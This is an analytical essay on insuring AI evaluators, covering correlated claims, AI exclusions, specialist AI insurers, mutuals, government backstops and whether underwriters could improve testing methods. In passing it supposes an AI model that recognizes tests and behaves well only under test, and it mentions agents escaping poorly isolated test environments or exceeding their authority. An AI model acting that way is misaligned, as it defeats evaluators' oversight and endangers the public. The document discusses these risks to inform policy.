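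The European Union's solvency rules require an insurer to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. For 50 independent policies, that is enough to pay four claims, or $20 million. But the shared flaw has a 0.6% chance of appearing, slightly more than one in 200, so the insurer would need the full $250 million. If the chance were 0.4%, the insurer would no longer be required to hold this much, but without the money it would still fail if the flaw appeared.

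Investors expect a return on the money an insurer holds in reserve. If they want 10% a year on everything beyond the expected losses, the $100,000 premium rises to $130,000 for independent policies and $590,000 for correlated ones, before the insurer's other costs. For the hypothetical evaluator with a $3 million budget, correlation would raise the premium from about 4% of spending to almost 20%.

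An insurer that sold only this cover would have to charge something like the higher price. A large insurer that also covers buildings and ships could charge much less, because a flaw in AI tests is unlikely to come to light in the same year as a major hurricane. The same reserves can support several unrelated risks.

### What evaluators have in common

The figure of 0.3 is invented, and there are too few claims to estimate a real one, but evaluators do share some causes of error.

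Many evaluators use the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. If a popular benchmark has a wrong answer key, or a developer accidentally trained its model on the answers, every report that relied on it may be wrong in the same direction. Evaluators also test the same few models. If three evaluators examined a model before release and all missed the same danger, one disaster could lead to claims against all three.

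Evaluators also share methods and assumptions. Most tests assume that a model behaves in the test roughly as it will in use, so a model that could recognize tests and behave well in them might mislead every evaluator. Evaluators often use an AI model to grade thousands of responses, and if they all use the same one, they will all miss the problems it fails to detect.

Choosing graders from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. By their formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges. They also describe an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theory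 attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Evaluators that shared no tools would probably still miss some of the same dangers.

However, these studies measured errors, and most errors by evaluators will never lead to a claim. Someone must also suffer a loss, blame the evaluator and decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost. Claims are therefore probably less correlated than errors, but the table shows that even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the standard deviation.

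A change in the law could also cause many claims at once. If a court ruled that evaluators owed a duty of care to outsiders, people could sue over years of old reports. Under claims-made policies, they would all fall on the policies in force when the claims were made. Trout argues that liability insurance works better when the law is stable, because insurers can't price a policy confidently if courts may change its meaning. He gives the near-collapse of the American liability insurance market in the 1970s and 1980s as background.

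### Does the risk of catastrophe make evaluators uninsurable?

An evaluator can be insurable even though an AI catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, because a policy with a $5 million limit pays at most $5 million toward an award, however large the disaster. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, which is at least 80 times that limit.

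The insurer still has to estimate the chance of a claim. If ten evaluators had held policies for three years without a claim, the insurer would learn very little from their record. Even if each evaluator had a 5% chance of a claim each year, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none. Insurers can charge extra for this uncertainty, but a premium high enough to be safe for the insurer may be more than an evaluator can pay.

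A study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database (as reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*). Eling warns that these figures also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and that insurers should not treat them as estimates of losses.

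Insurers have priced other risks without a long record of claims, for instance by using physical models of hurricanes and models of how terrorists might attack. Trout finds that insurers can generally price dangers they can identify, even when the odds are uncertain, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. A badly isolated hacking test is a danger they can identify, but an unfamiliar kind of AI failure that every evaluator missed would be much harder to price.

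Defence costs are another obstacle. Lawyers for disaster victims tend to sue everyone who might be responsible, including evaluators that did good work. Suppose each evaluator had a 10% yearly chance of facing a baseless lawsuit that cost $1 million to defend. These lawsuits would cost the insurer another $100,000 per policy on average, as much as the real claims. If the policy paid for lawyers on top of its limit, as some liability policies do, the limit would not cap the insurer's total cost. Putting legal costs inside the limit, as Corvus does, caps the total but leaves less money for victims.

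The most serious obstacle is that one failure could trigger many kinds of policy at once. An insurer might cover an evaluator for $5 million, the developer whose model it tested for $50 million, and 200 businesses that use the model for $1 million each. If a hidden fault caused losses for all of them, the insurer could owe $255 million. The evaluator's policy would account for only 2% of that, so refusing it would barely reduce the insurer's exposure. But the insurer might refuse it anyway, since it is easier to turn away one unfamiliar customer than 200 ordinary businesses.

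Insurers can still offer a limited policy when a catastrophe is possible, though the risk may make the policy expensive or hard to find. The limit keeps the insurer's loss manageable but leaves victims almost entirely uncompensated. If a disaster caused $1 billion in losses, a policy with a $5 million limit would cover 0.5% of them.

### How the insurance industry responded

In 2025 and 2026, the reasons insurers gave publicly for caution were mostly about widespread losses. AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably become more likely over time, according to AI Central. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that Kalinich worried that one AI provider's mistake could lead to 10,000 related claims.

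Insurers have prepared to withdraw cover for generative AI on a large scale. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review which found that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. It says insurers have made limited use of these exclusions so far, but Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* warns that customers could lose existing cover at a later renewal with little time to replace it.

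In October 2026, Nick Studer, the head of Marsh's insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Marsh will recommend other insurers to clients that face AI exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date" but that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh negotiates on behalf of insurance buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

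Insurers may already carry much of the risk without having priced it, through policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses. The industry calls this "silent" cover. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) lists professional indemnity among the affected policies and warns that the unmodelled risk is concentrated in a few AI providers.

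The 90% estimate comes from a report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), whose lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Other co-authors of the report came from established insurers, brokers and universities, and have less to gain from a new market. Still, the 90% figure is an estimate of cover that insurers by definition haven't measured.

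Some British insurers have begun writing AI cover explicitly into their main business policies, while American insurers focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. An evaluator with offices in both countries might find better terms in London, if the policy also covers claims brought in the United States.

### What the new AI insurers sell

A small market has grown up for policies that cover AI losses expressly. Four of the best-known sellers offer the following.

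| Seller | What it insures | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents, after testing against its own standard, AIUC-1 | Companies that sell or use AI agents |
| Armilla | Liability for AI failures, after a technical assessment of the system | Mid-sized and larger developers and users of complex AI |
| Testudo | Liability for harm from generative AI | Businesses that use other companies' models |
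| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Companies that sell or use AI models |

AIUC combines insurance with a standard and independent audits, and bases its prices on how safe the AI system is (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy based on the standard.

Armilla began in 2021 as an AI evaluation company and launched its liability insurance in April 2025. Buckley (2026) reports in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* that Armilla has declined applicants when their controls were immature and it could not confidently assess how they used AI. It sometimes refers these applicants to advisers who can help them become insurable.

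Testudo works much faster. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it could quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business, AI application and model supplier. Asking about the supplier is a simple way to track how many customers depend on the same model.

Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), offers limits of up to $50 million, according to a spokesman quoted in the Wall Street Journal report. Ten of the $5 million policies in the earlier example would fit within that limit. But the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, and the head of Testudo told the newspaper that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

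All four of these products are designed to insure against failures of AI systems, not evaluators' professional mistakes. Some policy terms on the market would also suit evaluators badly. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. An evaluator might test several unreleased models in a year because nobody can yet explain how they behave.

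Cowbell may come closer with a policy it plans to offer from January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant to cover claims, including those for injury and property damage, that arise when agents exceed their authority or produce inaccurate or unsafe outputs. That could help an evaluator if its AI grader misread test results or an agent it was testing escaped. It would be less useful if human researchers misjudged accurate results, and Cowbell might not want to insure an organization that deliberately provokes dangerous behavior.

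For now, an evaluator's most realistic source of cover is an ordinary professional policy without an AI exclusion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into those that insurers cover expressly, cover silently or exclude, and those beyond conventional private insurance. A mistaken report on a model would usually be covered silently, but the insurer could exclude such errors at the next renewal.

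An insurer could also narrow the cover. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and describes policies that exclude any AI failure affecting many customers at once. In the example of 50 policies, excluding the shared flaw would leave each evaluator with a 1.4% chance of an insured claim and reduce the expected cost of each policy from $100,000 to about $70,000. More evaluators could then afford insurance, but the victims of the shared flaw would receive nothing from the 50 policies.

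### An insurer that evaluators own

If commercial insurers won't cover evaluators at an acceptable price, evaluators could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members pay premiums, the mutual pays claims, and any money left over stays with the mutual or returns to the members. The mutual doesn't need to earn a profit for outside investors.

Suppose 20 evaluators form a mutual that gives each of them $5 million of cover for $100,000 a year. If each has a 2% chance of a full claim each year, the $2 million in annual premiums equals the expected losses. But a single claim would cost more than two years of premiums, and the chance of at least one in the first year is one in three. The mutual would therefore need reinsurance and start-up capital, perhaps from foundations.

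If a reinsurer covered the part of each claim above $1 million, it would pay $4 million of a $5 million loss. The evaluator at fault might pay the first $100,000 and the mutual the other $900,000. If the mutual recovered its share equally from all 20 members, each would pay $45,000. The evaluator at fault would then lose $145,000 in total, instead of the $2 million it would lose without insurance, so it would have much less financial reason to be careful. But the other 19 members would lose $855,000 between them, which would give them a reason to insist on good precautions. Trout concludes that mutuals and other specialized insurers are particularly good at controlling moral hazard.

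However, a mutual made up only of evaluators would take heavy losses if they all made the same mistake. Full claims against all 20 members would cost $100 million, of which the reinsurer would pay $80 million and the mutual $18 million. To cover the mutual's share, each member would have to pay $900,000, nearly a third of the hypothetical evaluator's yearly budget. The reinsurer would probably cap its total yearly payments to protect itself from such an event. The mutual could do the same, but claimants would then have to share whatever money was available.

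In the United States, the mutual could operate as a risk retention group. Congress created these groups in their current form in the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, during a shortage of liability cover. The members must own the group and face similar or related liability risks. Once one state has licensed the group, it can insure members in other states without a separate licence in each, which matters for an industry with few potential members in any one state. But the group may sell only liability insurance, and its members are not protected by state guaranty funds, which pay some claims when ordinary insurers fail. If the group ran out of money, victims would again have to seek compensation from an evaluator with few assets.

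Admitting other professions would reduce the correlation. Companies that test clients' computer security face some of the same legal risks as evaluators, but they don't all depend on the same AI benchmarks. A group that combined the two might find reinsurance more easily. The security companies would need a reason to join, though, since many of them can already buy ordinary policies.

### Captives and cover bought by developers

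A captive is an insurer owned by the organization it insures. A single evaluator could put $1 million into a captive, which would set the money aside for claims and might give the evaluator access to reinsurers. Without reinsurance, the captive would work much like a trust deposit. The evaluator would keep its incentive to take care, but victims would have no money to claim beyond the evaluator's own.

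Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement with a pure captive, which insures only its owner. He would require a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a mutual they owned together. An insurer with few customers and very large potential losses has to study its customers beforehand, because it can't wait for claims to learn which ones are dangerous.

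Evaluators could buy cover from such a mutual, and its much larger reserves could easily support their small policies. But the developers would own the insurer that set evaluators' premiums and handled claims against them. An evaluator that published a damaging report about one of those developers might wonder whether this would affect its next renewal.

Developers could also buy cover for evaluators, either by adding them to their own policies or by paying for a separate policy for each assessment. This would help a nonprofit such as METR, which has no client fees to pay a premium with. In their paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require developers that sell to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks, and that governments decide quickly whether to approve the exclusions insurers have requested. Neither of these measures would automatically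 cover the evaluator.

If the evaluator and the developer shared a policy, they would compete for one coverage limit. Liability policies also commonly exclude lawsuits between the parties they cover, so the evaluator might have no protection if the developer sued it. A separate policy for the evaluator avoids both problems if it covers claims by the developer.

The arrangement would also have to prevent the developer from cancelling the policy after an unwelcome report. The developer could pay the whole premium before testing began, including for several years of cover for later claims. Alternatively, all developers could pay into an independent fund that bought the policies. In either case, as when a donor pays, the evaluator would benefit from a discount for good practice only if the payer passed some of it on.

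### Government backstops

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover AI losses that private insurers won't. The best-known American precedent is nuclear power. Artzt and deVadoss recount that no insurer in the 1950s would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At first, the government promised up to $500 million above the private insurance then available. For large commercial reactors, Congress later replaced this promise with payments from the reactors' owners.

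The current system has three layers. The amounts are approximate, and the second layer rises with inflation.

| Damage | Who pays | Effect on the owner's reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500m | Private insurers, from the owner's premiums | Depends on whether carelessness raises the premium |
| The next $15bn | Owners of all large reactors, up to about $158m per reactor | The owner at fault pays about 1%, but other owners have a reason to watch it |
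| Above that | No one is committed in advance. Congress decides on any further compensation | A larger disaster costs the owner no more in damages |

The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, in yearly instalments, so the system makes a large sum available without requiring them to set it aside beforehand. It relies on most of the owners remaining able to pay. That is a reasonable assumption for about 95 reactors, because an accident at one does not physically damage the others, though it could still lead regulators to close them.

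Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a pool they funded might be too small to cover a catastrophe. If five developers each promised $3 billion, they would provide $15 billion, but an AI catastrophe might cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to an AIUC estimate reported by PYMNTS. According to the same report, businesses would slow their adoption of AI after a catastrophe and investors would leave the industry, so one company's accident could reduce every other developer's ability to pay just when the money is needed.

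*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the report led by AIUC, suggests tools for such losses, including a developers' mutual, special liability rules, government backstops and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which goes to pay for the damage. A developer would have more reason to take care if a poor safety record raised the interest rate it had to offer. These bonds usually cover very large sums, so an evaluator would benefit only if a developer or mutual arranged for the proceeds to cover the evaluator's liability too.

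Under the Price-Anderson system, insurance and payments from reactor owners cover anyone liable for a nuclear accident, including suppliers and contractors. If an engineering firm's careless inspection contributed to an accident, victims would collect from these sources instead of having to rely on the firm's assets. A similar system for AI would give victims of a negligent assessment access to billions of dollars, far more than any evaluator could insure for.

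But the evaluator would then have almost nothing to lose from a lawsuit over its mistake. Trout finds that insurance is most effective as regulation when the law places liability on a single party. If that party were the developer, the evaluator would answer to the developer under its contract and perhaps to a regulator, but no longer to the victims. Lawmakers could preserve some incentive to be careful by letting the pool recover a limited sum, such as $1 million, from a negligent evaluator. The evaluator could insure most of this.

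A free government backstop could also weaken developers' incentives to limit risk, because they would keep the profits from a risky model while taxpayers bore the largest losses. The government could charge developers a premium based on risk, but it would have as much trouble as private insurers estimating how likely those losses are.

Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 after the September 2001 attacks to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products and services despite the threat of huge lawsuits. A seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. The required amount cannot exceed what the seller can reasonably obtain without distorting its prices. If an act of terrorism then leads to claims involving the product, the seller's liability cannot exceed the required insurance.

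Suppose the hypothetical evaluator, with $2 million in assets, had to carry $10 million of insurance under a similar law and faced a $50 million claim. Without the liability cap, the victims would collect $12 million and the evaluator would close. With the cap, they would collect $10 million, or one-sixth less, and the evaluator would pay only its deductible and could continue working. But if a developer could afford to pay a $5 billion claim in full and a similar law required it to carry $500 million of insurance, the cap would cost victims $4.5 billion.

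This type of cap therefore makes more sense for small evaluators than for large developers. Its main drawback is that it weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful, because the evaluator's own $2 million would no longer be at risk. To make up for that, the government's review would have to include checking the evaluator's methods before granting the protection, and the government would have to withdraw it if the methods deteriorated.

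The required policy would also have to cover the harm in question. If an evaluator met its insurance requirement with a policy like Corvus's and then missed a model's ability to help terrorists make a biological weapon, the law would limit the victims' compensation to $10 million, and the insurer could refuse to pay any of it.

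## Whether insurers would improve evaluators' methods

Insurance makes a thinly funded evaluator more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful the evaluator is, as Shavell showed in his model. A fire insurer can inspect a building's sprinklers, but much of an evaluator's care goes into trying to draw out an AI model's capabilities, and an outsider can't easily tell a good attempt from a poor one.

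### What an underwriter could ask for

The table lists six demands an underwriter could make before offering a policy. The costs are rough guesses for the hypothetical evaluator with a $3 million yearly budget, assuming it does ten assessments a year at $300,000 each.

| Demand | What the insurer can observe | Cost per assessment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written protocol, fixed before testing | The document and its date, and from the logs whether staff followed it | $5,000 | Makes selective reporting harder |
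| A record of how hard staff tried to draw out the model's abilities | Hours, tools and number of attempts, but not skill | $5,000 for the record, more if it prompts extra work | Improves only if staff try harder as a result |
| Isolation of test systems | Almost everything, by scanning the network | $10,000 or more | None, but it prevents escapes |
| Review by a second person | That a review took place, but not how thorough it was | $10,000 | Catches some errors |
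| Stated limits for each conclusion | Everything, by reading the report | Almost nothing | None, but readers are less likely to rely on it too much |
| Repetition of a sample of tests by another team | Whether the two sets of results agree | $30,000 to $60,000 | Catches errors that the teams don't share |

Nobody has measured how much any of these practices would improve AI assessments, so the evidence on accuracy has to come from other fields. A protocol fixed in advance stops an evaluator from running thirty tests and reporting the ten that look best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Researchers began to register their planned outcomes publicly around 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of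 the 25 published later. Other research practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities, for example by writing better prompts, giving the model tools and letting it try again. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt, an evaluator that tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. Fifty independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. An underwriter could require a minimum number of attempts, but an evaluator might meet that requirement by using the same bad prompt every time, and the underwriter couldn't tell whether a better prompt would have worked on the first attempt.

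Isolating the test environment is the easiest precaution to verify, because an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside it. But an insurer worried about the model escaping might demand an environment so closed that the model lacks tools it would have in ordinary use, or can tell that it is being tested. Either problem would make the evaluator's report less reliable, even though the evaluator would be safer to insure.

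A second reviewer often misses major errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent the papers to a journal's reviewers, who found about three per paper on average. Someone who reads only an evaluator's finished report may miss even more, because many of the possible mistakes are in the code or in thousands of model responses.

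There is better evidence for repeating tests. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. Other engineers repeated a sample of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the repeated measurements achieved alone. The auditors also often knew the right answer and reported another, whereas an AI evaluator may make an honest mistake that a second team would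 make too.

Isolation and stated limits, the demands that an insurer can verify most cheaply and completely, therefore do the least to make a report correct. Verifying the other demands may also require the developer's consent. If the model is unreleased, the evaluator usually can't show an insurer the test logs, let alone give another team access to the model, unless its contract with the developer allows it.

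### The case for insurers as regulators

Insurers have sometimes been better than governments at getting firms to take precautions. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers have both the information and the motive to do this. An insurer sees losses at many firms, so it can learn which precautions work. If it finds a cheap one, it can require policyholders to adopt it, lower its premiums and attract customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it saves the payout on every loss it prevents.

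The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the same paper, gives examples of what some insurers do to reduce losses. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine how a landfill is built, and workers' compensation insurers advise employers on how to arrange a workplace and train staff. American car insurers often take 20% off the premium for a car with Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover it after a theft. The device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit that an insurer covering many of those cars has a reason to pay for but an individual owner does not.

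Evaluators have a similar problem with shared tools. Suppose that a popular benchmark has a wrong answer key, which adds 0.1 percentage points to each evaluator's yearly chance of a $5 million claim. Finding the error would cost $100,000. The discovery is worth only $5,000 a year to an insurer that covers one evaluator, but an insurer that covered 30 would avoid $150,000 in expected claims in the first year if it paid for the check and warned them all. Checking shared tools is probably the most useful thing an insurer could do for evaluators' methods, and it doesn't require judging any particular evaluator.

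Insurers also have tools other than premiums. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven kinds of regulatory activity by liability insurers, including pricing, contract design and claims management. An insurer can refuse to cover an evaluator that doesn't do a second review, even if it can't estimate how much that review reduces risk.

### What cyber insurers did instead

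Insurance is a good regulator only if it prevents more losses than it causes through moral hazard. Trout (2026) acknowledges in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that critics regard insurers' safety work as a bandage for a problem that insurance itself creates. If cover led evaluators to cause ten more accidents and the insurer's rules prevented six, the insurer could truthfully advertise that it had prevented six accidents, even though there would be four more than without insurance.

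Two of these critics, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. According to Trout, they argue that once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. In the benchmark example, if three insurers each covered ten evaluators, finding the error would save each insurer only $50,000 a year. An insurer that expected its customers to switch after a year would not spend $100,000 on the search.

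Cyber insurance is the critics' main example. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, hoping insurers would spread good security practices by rewarding them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did not improve security. Most insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which couldn't show, for instance, that a company used two-step logins but had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. They based most premiums on the customer's revenue and industry, so spending more on security brought little or no discount.

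Questionnaires would work no better for evaluators. If an insurer asked whether a second person reviews each report, an evaluator whose reviewer spent two weeks on the data would answer "yes", and so would one whose reviewer spent an hour on the summary.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says that insurers could have examined their customers more closely, but brokers and clients pressed them not to. Insurers also had trouble learning from claims, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. Insurers failed to predict the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Lukasz Szpruch, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, gave a similar account to the panel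 that Buckley reported on, and said that companies often chose the insurers that required the least scrutiny.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and insurers have agreed to require a few controls, such as two-step logins. These changes would help with evaluators' network security, but they wouldn't help an insurer judge whether an evaluator had asked a model the right questions.

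He also replies that even a crude premium has some value, because it rises with a company's activity and so discourages too much of it. That may be useful for a developer racing to release models, but it could be harmful for an evaluator. If an insurer charged by the number of assessments, the evaluator would have a reason to carry out fewer, and the public may already get too few.

Market growth is weak evidence for either side. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect AI insurance to develop much like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Insurers can earn that much by predicting their customers' losses without reducing them.

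### Fuel tanks, boardrooms, law firms and reactors

Some of the best evidence in favor of insurers comes from American petrol stations. Owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay to clean up a leak, and many states created public funds to cover the cost. The funds generally didn't charge more for riskier tanks, but private insurers did. Using 14 years of data on individual sites, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that leaks became more than 20% less frequent after a switch from a state fund to private insurance. By their estimate, the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years and avoided more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm.

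This is a large effect, but the study compares private insurance with a public fund that gave owners very little reason to prevent leaks. It doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. The insurers could also easily check a tank's age and construction, which help to predict whether it will leak. No similarly easy-to-check feature is known to predict whether an evaluator's report is wrong.

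Directors' and officers' insurance is closer to the evaluators' case, because many of the claims are about misleading information. It pays, for example, when shareholders sue a company's leaders over false accounts. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith (2006) interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and corporate risk managers about what insurers did to prevent such claims. They found that insurers neither monitored how public companies were run nor gave them loss-prevention programs. The study has no figure to compare with the 20% fall in leaks, but it describes an established market with large policies and wealthy customers, where insurers should have been able to afford monitoring.

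Lawyers sell judgment too, and their mutual insurers have taken prevention more seriously. The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which large American law firms own, employs lawyers to advise its members on avoiding claims and expects each firm to put a partner in charge of prevention. A partner who is unsure whether to accept a client can ask someone who understands the work. The number of claims this prevents is hard to estimate, because careful firms may be more likely to join. Much of the advice also concerns problems a firm can check for, such as conflicts of interest, while an evaluator's hardest problem is finding a danger nobody has noticed.

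The strongest example is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect and grade plants. The teams include staff on loan from other operators. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. A bad inspection can therefore raise an operator's premiums as well as embarrass it in front of its peers. A separate insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers operators' liability to the public, and has its own nuclear engineers inspect plants and help set premiums.

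Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten while output per plant has risen, and gives insurers much of the credit. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so the two influences are hard to separate. Insurers did show that they could assess an unfamiliar danger with very little data. In the 1970s they estimated the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). That was roughly right, while a government estimate of one in 20,000 was far too low.

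But NEIL covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns, so it loses money whenever a serious accident happens, whoever was at fault. An evaluator's liability insurer would lose money only if someone sued and had a reasonable case, so a mistaken assessment could contribute to a great deal of harm without costing the insurer anything.

### Small policies, rare claims

Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if governments relied more on insurance, but his 2025 framework gives several reasons to expect little from an ordinary insurer of evaluators. The first step is to assess how far people's incentives already fall short of the right level of care, and the second is to assess whether insurers have the means and motive to close the gap. Small evaluators could never pay for a catastrophe, so there is plenty of room for improvement under the first step, but the case for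 insurance is weak under the second.

The most obvious problem is that the policies would be small. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention than smaller ones. He puts typical premiums for technology E&O insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the limit, or $30,000 to $300,000 a year for a $10 million policy. At the costs in the table, repeating a sample of tests from all ten of the evaluator's assessments would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which would use up even the largest of those premiums before the insurer paid any claims.

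The policy limit also reduces the insurer's interest in preventing a catastrophe, much as having few assets reduces the evaluator's. In the earlier worked case, $300,000 of extra tests would cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, which is worth $5 million to society. With a $10 million limit, the tests would save the insurer at most $100,000, so it has no financial reason to insist on them, even if it can observe perfectly whether the evaluator runs them.

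Claims are also too rare for an insurer to learn from them which methods work. Suppose an insurer covers 50 evaluators, and 25 of them have a second team repeat some of their tests, which cuts their yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer could expect one claim every two years from the evaluators that don't repeat tests and one every four years from those that do. It would take about 50 years of claims to distinguish this difference clearly from chance, and methods for testing AI models will change in that time.

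Delays make this worse. If a claim arrives years after the report, the insurer can't adjust the premium in time to correct the mistake, and the staff who made it may have left. Trout also mentions a suspicion that underwriters sometimes charge too little for such risks because their successors will have to deal with the losses. Claims-made policies let the insurer change its terms each year, which shortens the delay on its side, but they don't make claims arrive any sooner.

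An insurer could learn faster from mistakes that never become claims. When an evaluator reports that a model can't do something, outsiders often try to prove otherwise once the model is released. If they succeed within weeks using the same model and a simple prompt, the evaluator probably didn't try hard enough. An insurer could count these misses across its customers and ask about each one. It would have to allow for later changes to the model, and evaluators could protect their records by writing vaguer reports. But it would still get evidence about quality every few months instead of every few decades.

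Trout's most worrying point is that an insurer can cut its costs by reducing liability without reducing harm. It might tell an evaluator to fill its reports with disclaimers, stop publishing them or keep fewer notes. A detailed record of elicitation helps a second team find mistakes, but a cautious insurer might discourage it because it also helps a hospital's lawyer show that the evaluator skipped steps. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum rules for records and publication that apply to every evaluator.

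An evaluator that loses its cover to an AI exclusion learns nothing from it about how to improve its methods. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes such exclusions as "regulating by withdrawal".

### Would a mutual do better?

Trout prefers a specialized mutual, but he means the developers' mutual described earlier, with at least about $2 billion of cover for each company.

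He expects such a mutual to control risk better than an ordinary insurer would, partly because its members benefit directly when it prevents a loss. They also know a lot about each other's work and can put pressure on a careless member. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, since most of the expertise is in the industry. As the only insurer in its market, it could also pay for safety research without rivals taking the benefit.

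Much of this applies to evaluators too, although their policies would be far smaller. A mutual could draw its inspectors from other evaluators, who could recognize a serious attempt at elicitation. In the earlier example, 20 evaluators each paid their mutual $100,000 a year. Adding 10% to those premiums for prevention would raise $200,000 a year, enough to repeat tests from four assessments at $50,000 each. A member could then expect a check about once every five years, which would be a weak deterrent unless the mutual concentrated on high-stakes assessments or on evaluators with a history of misses.

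Inspectors from rival evaluators might also go easy on people they hope to work for, or use an inspection to learn a competitor's methods. Nuclear operators have less of this problem because a power station in Ohio rarely competes with one in California, whereas three evaluators may bid for the same contract with OpenAI. Outside members on the mutual's inspection committee would help.

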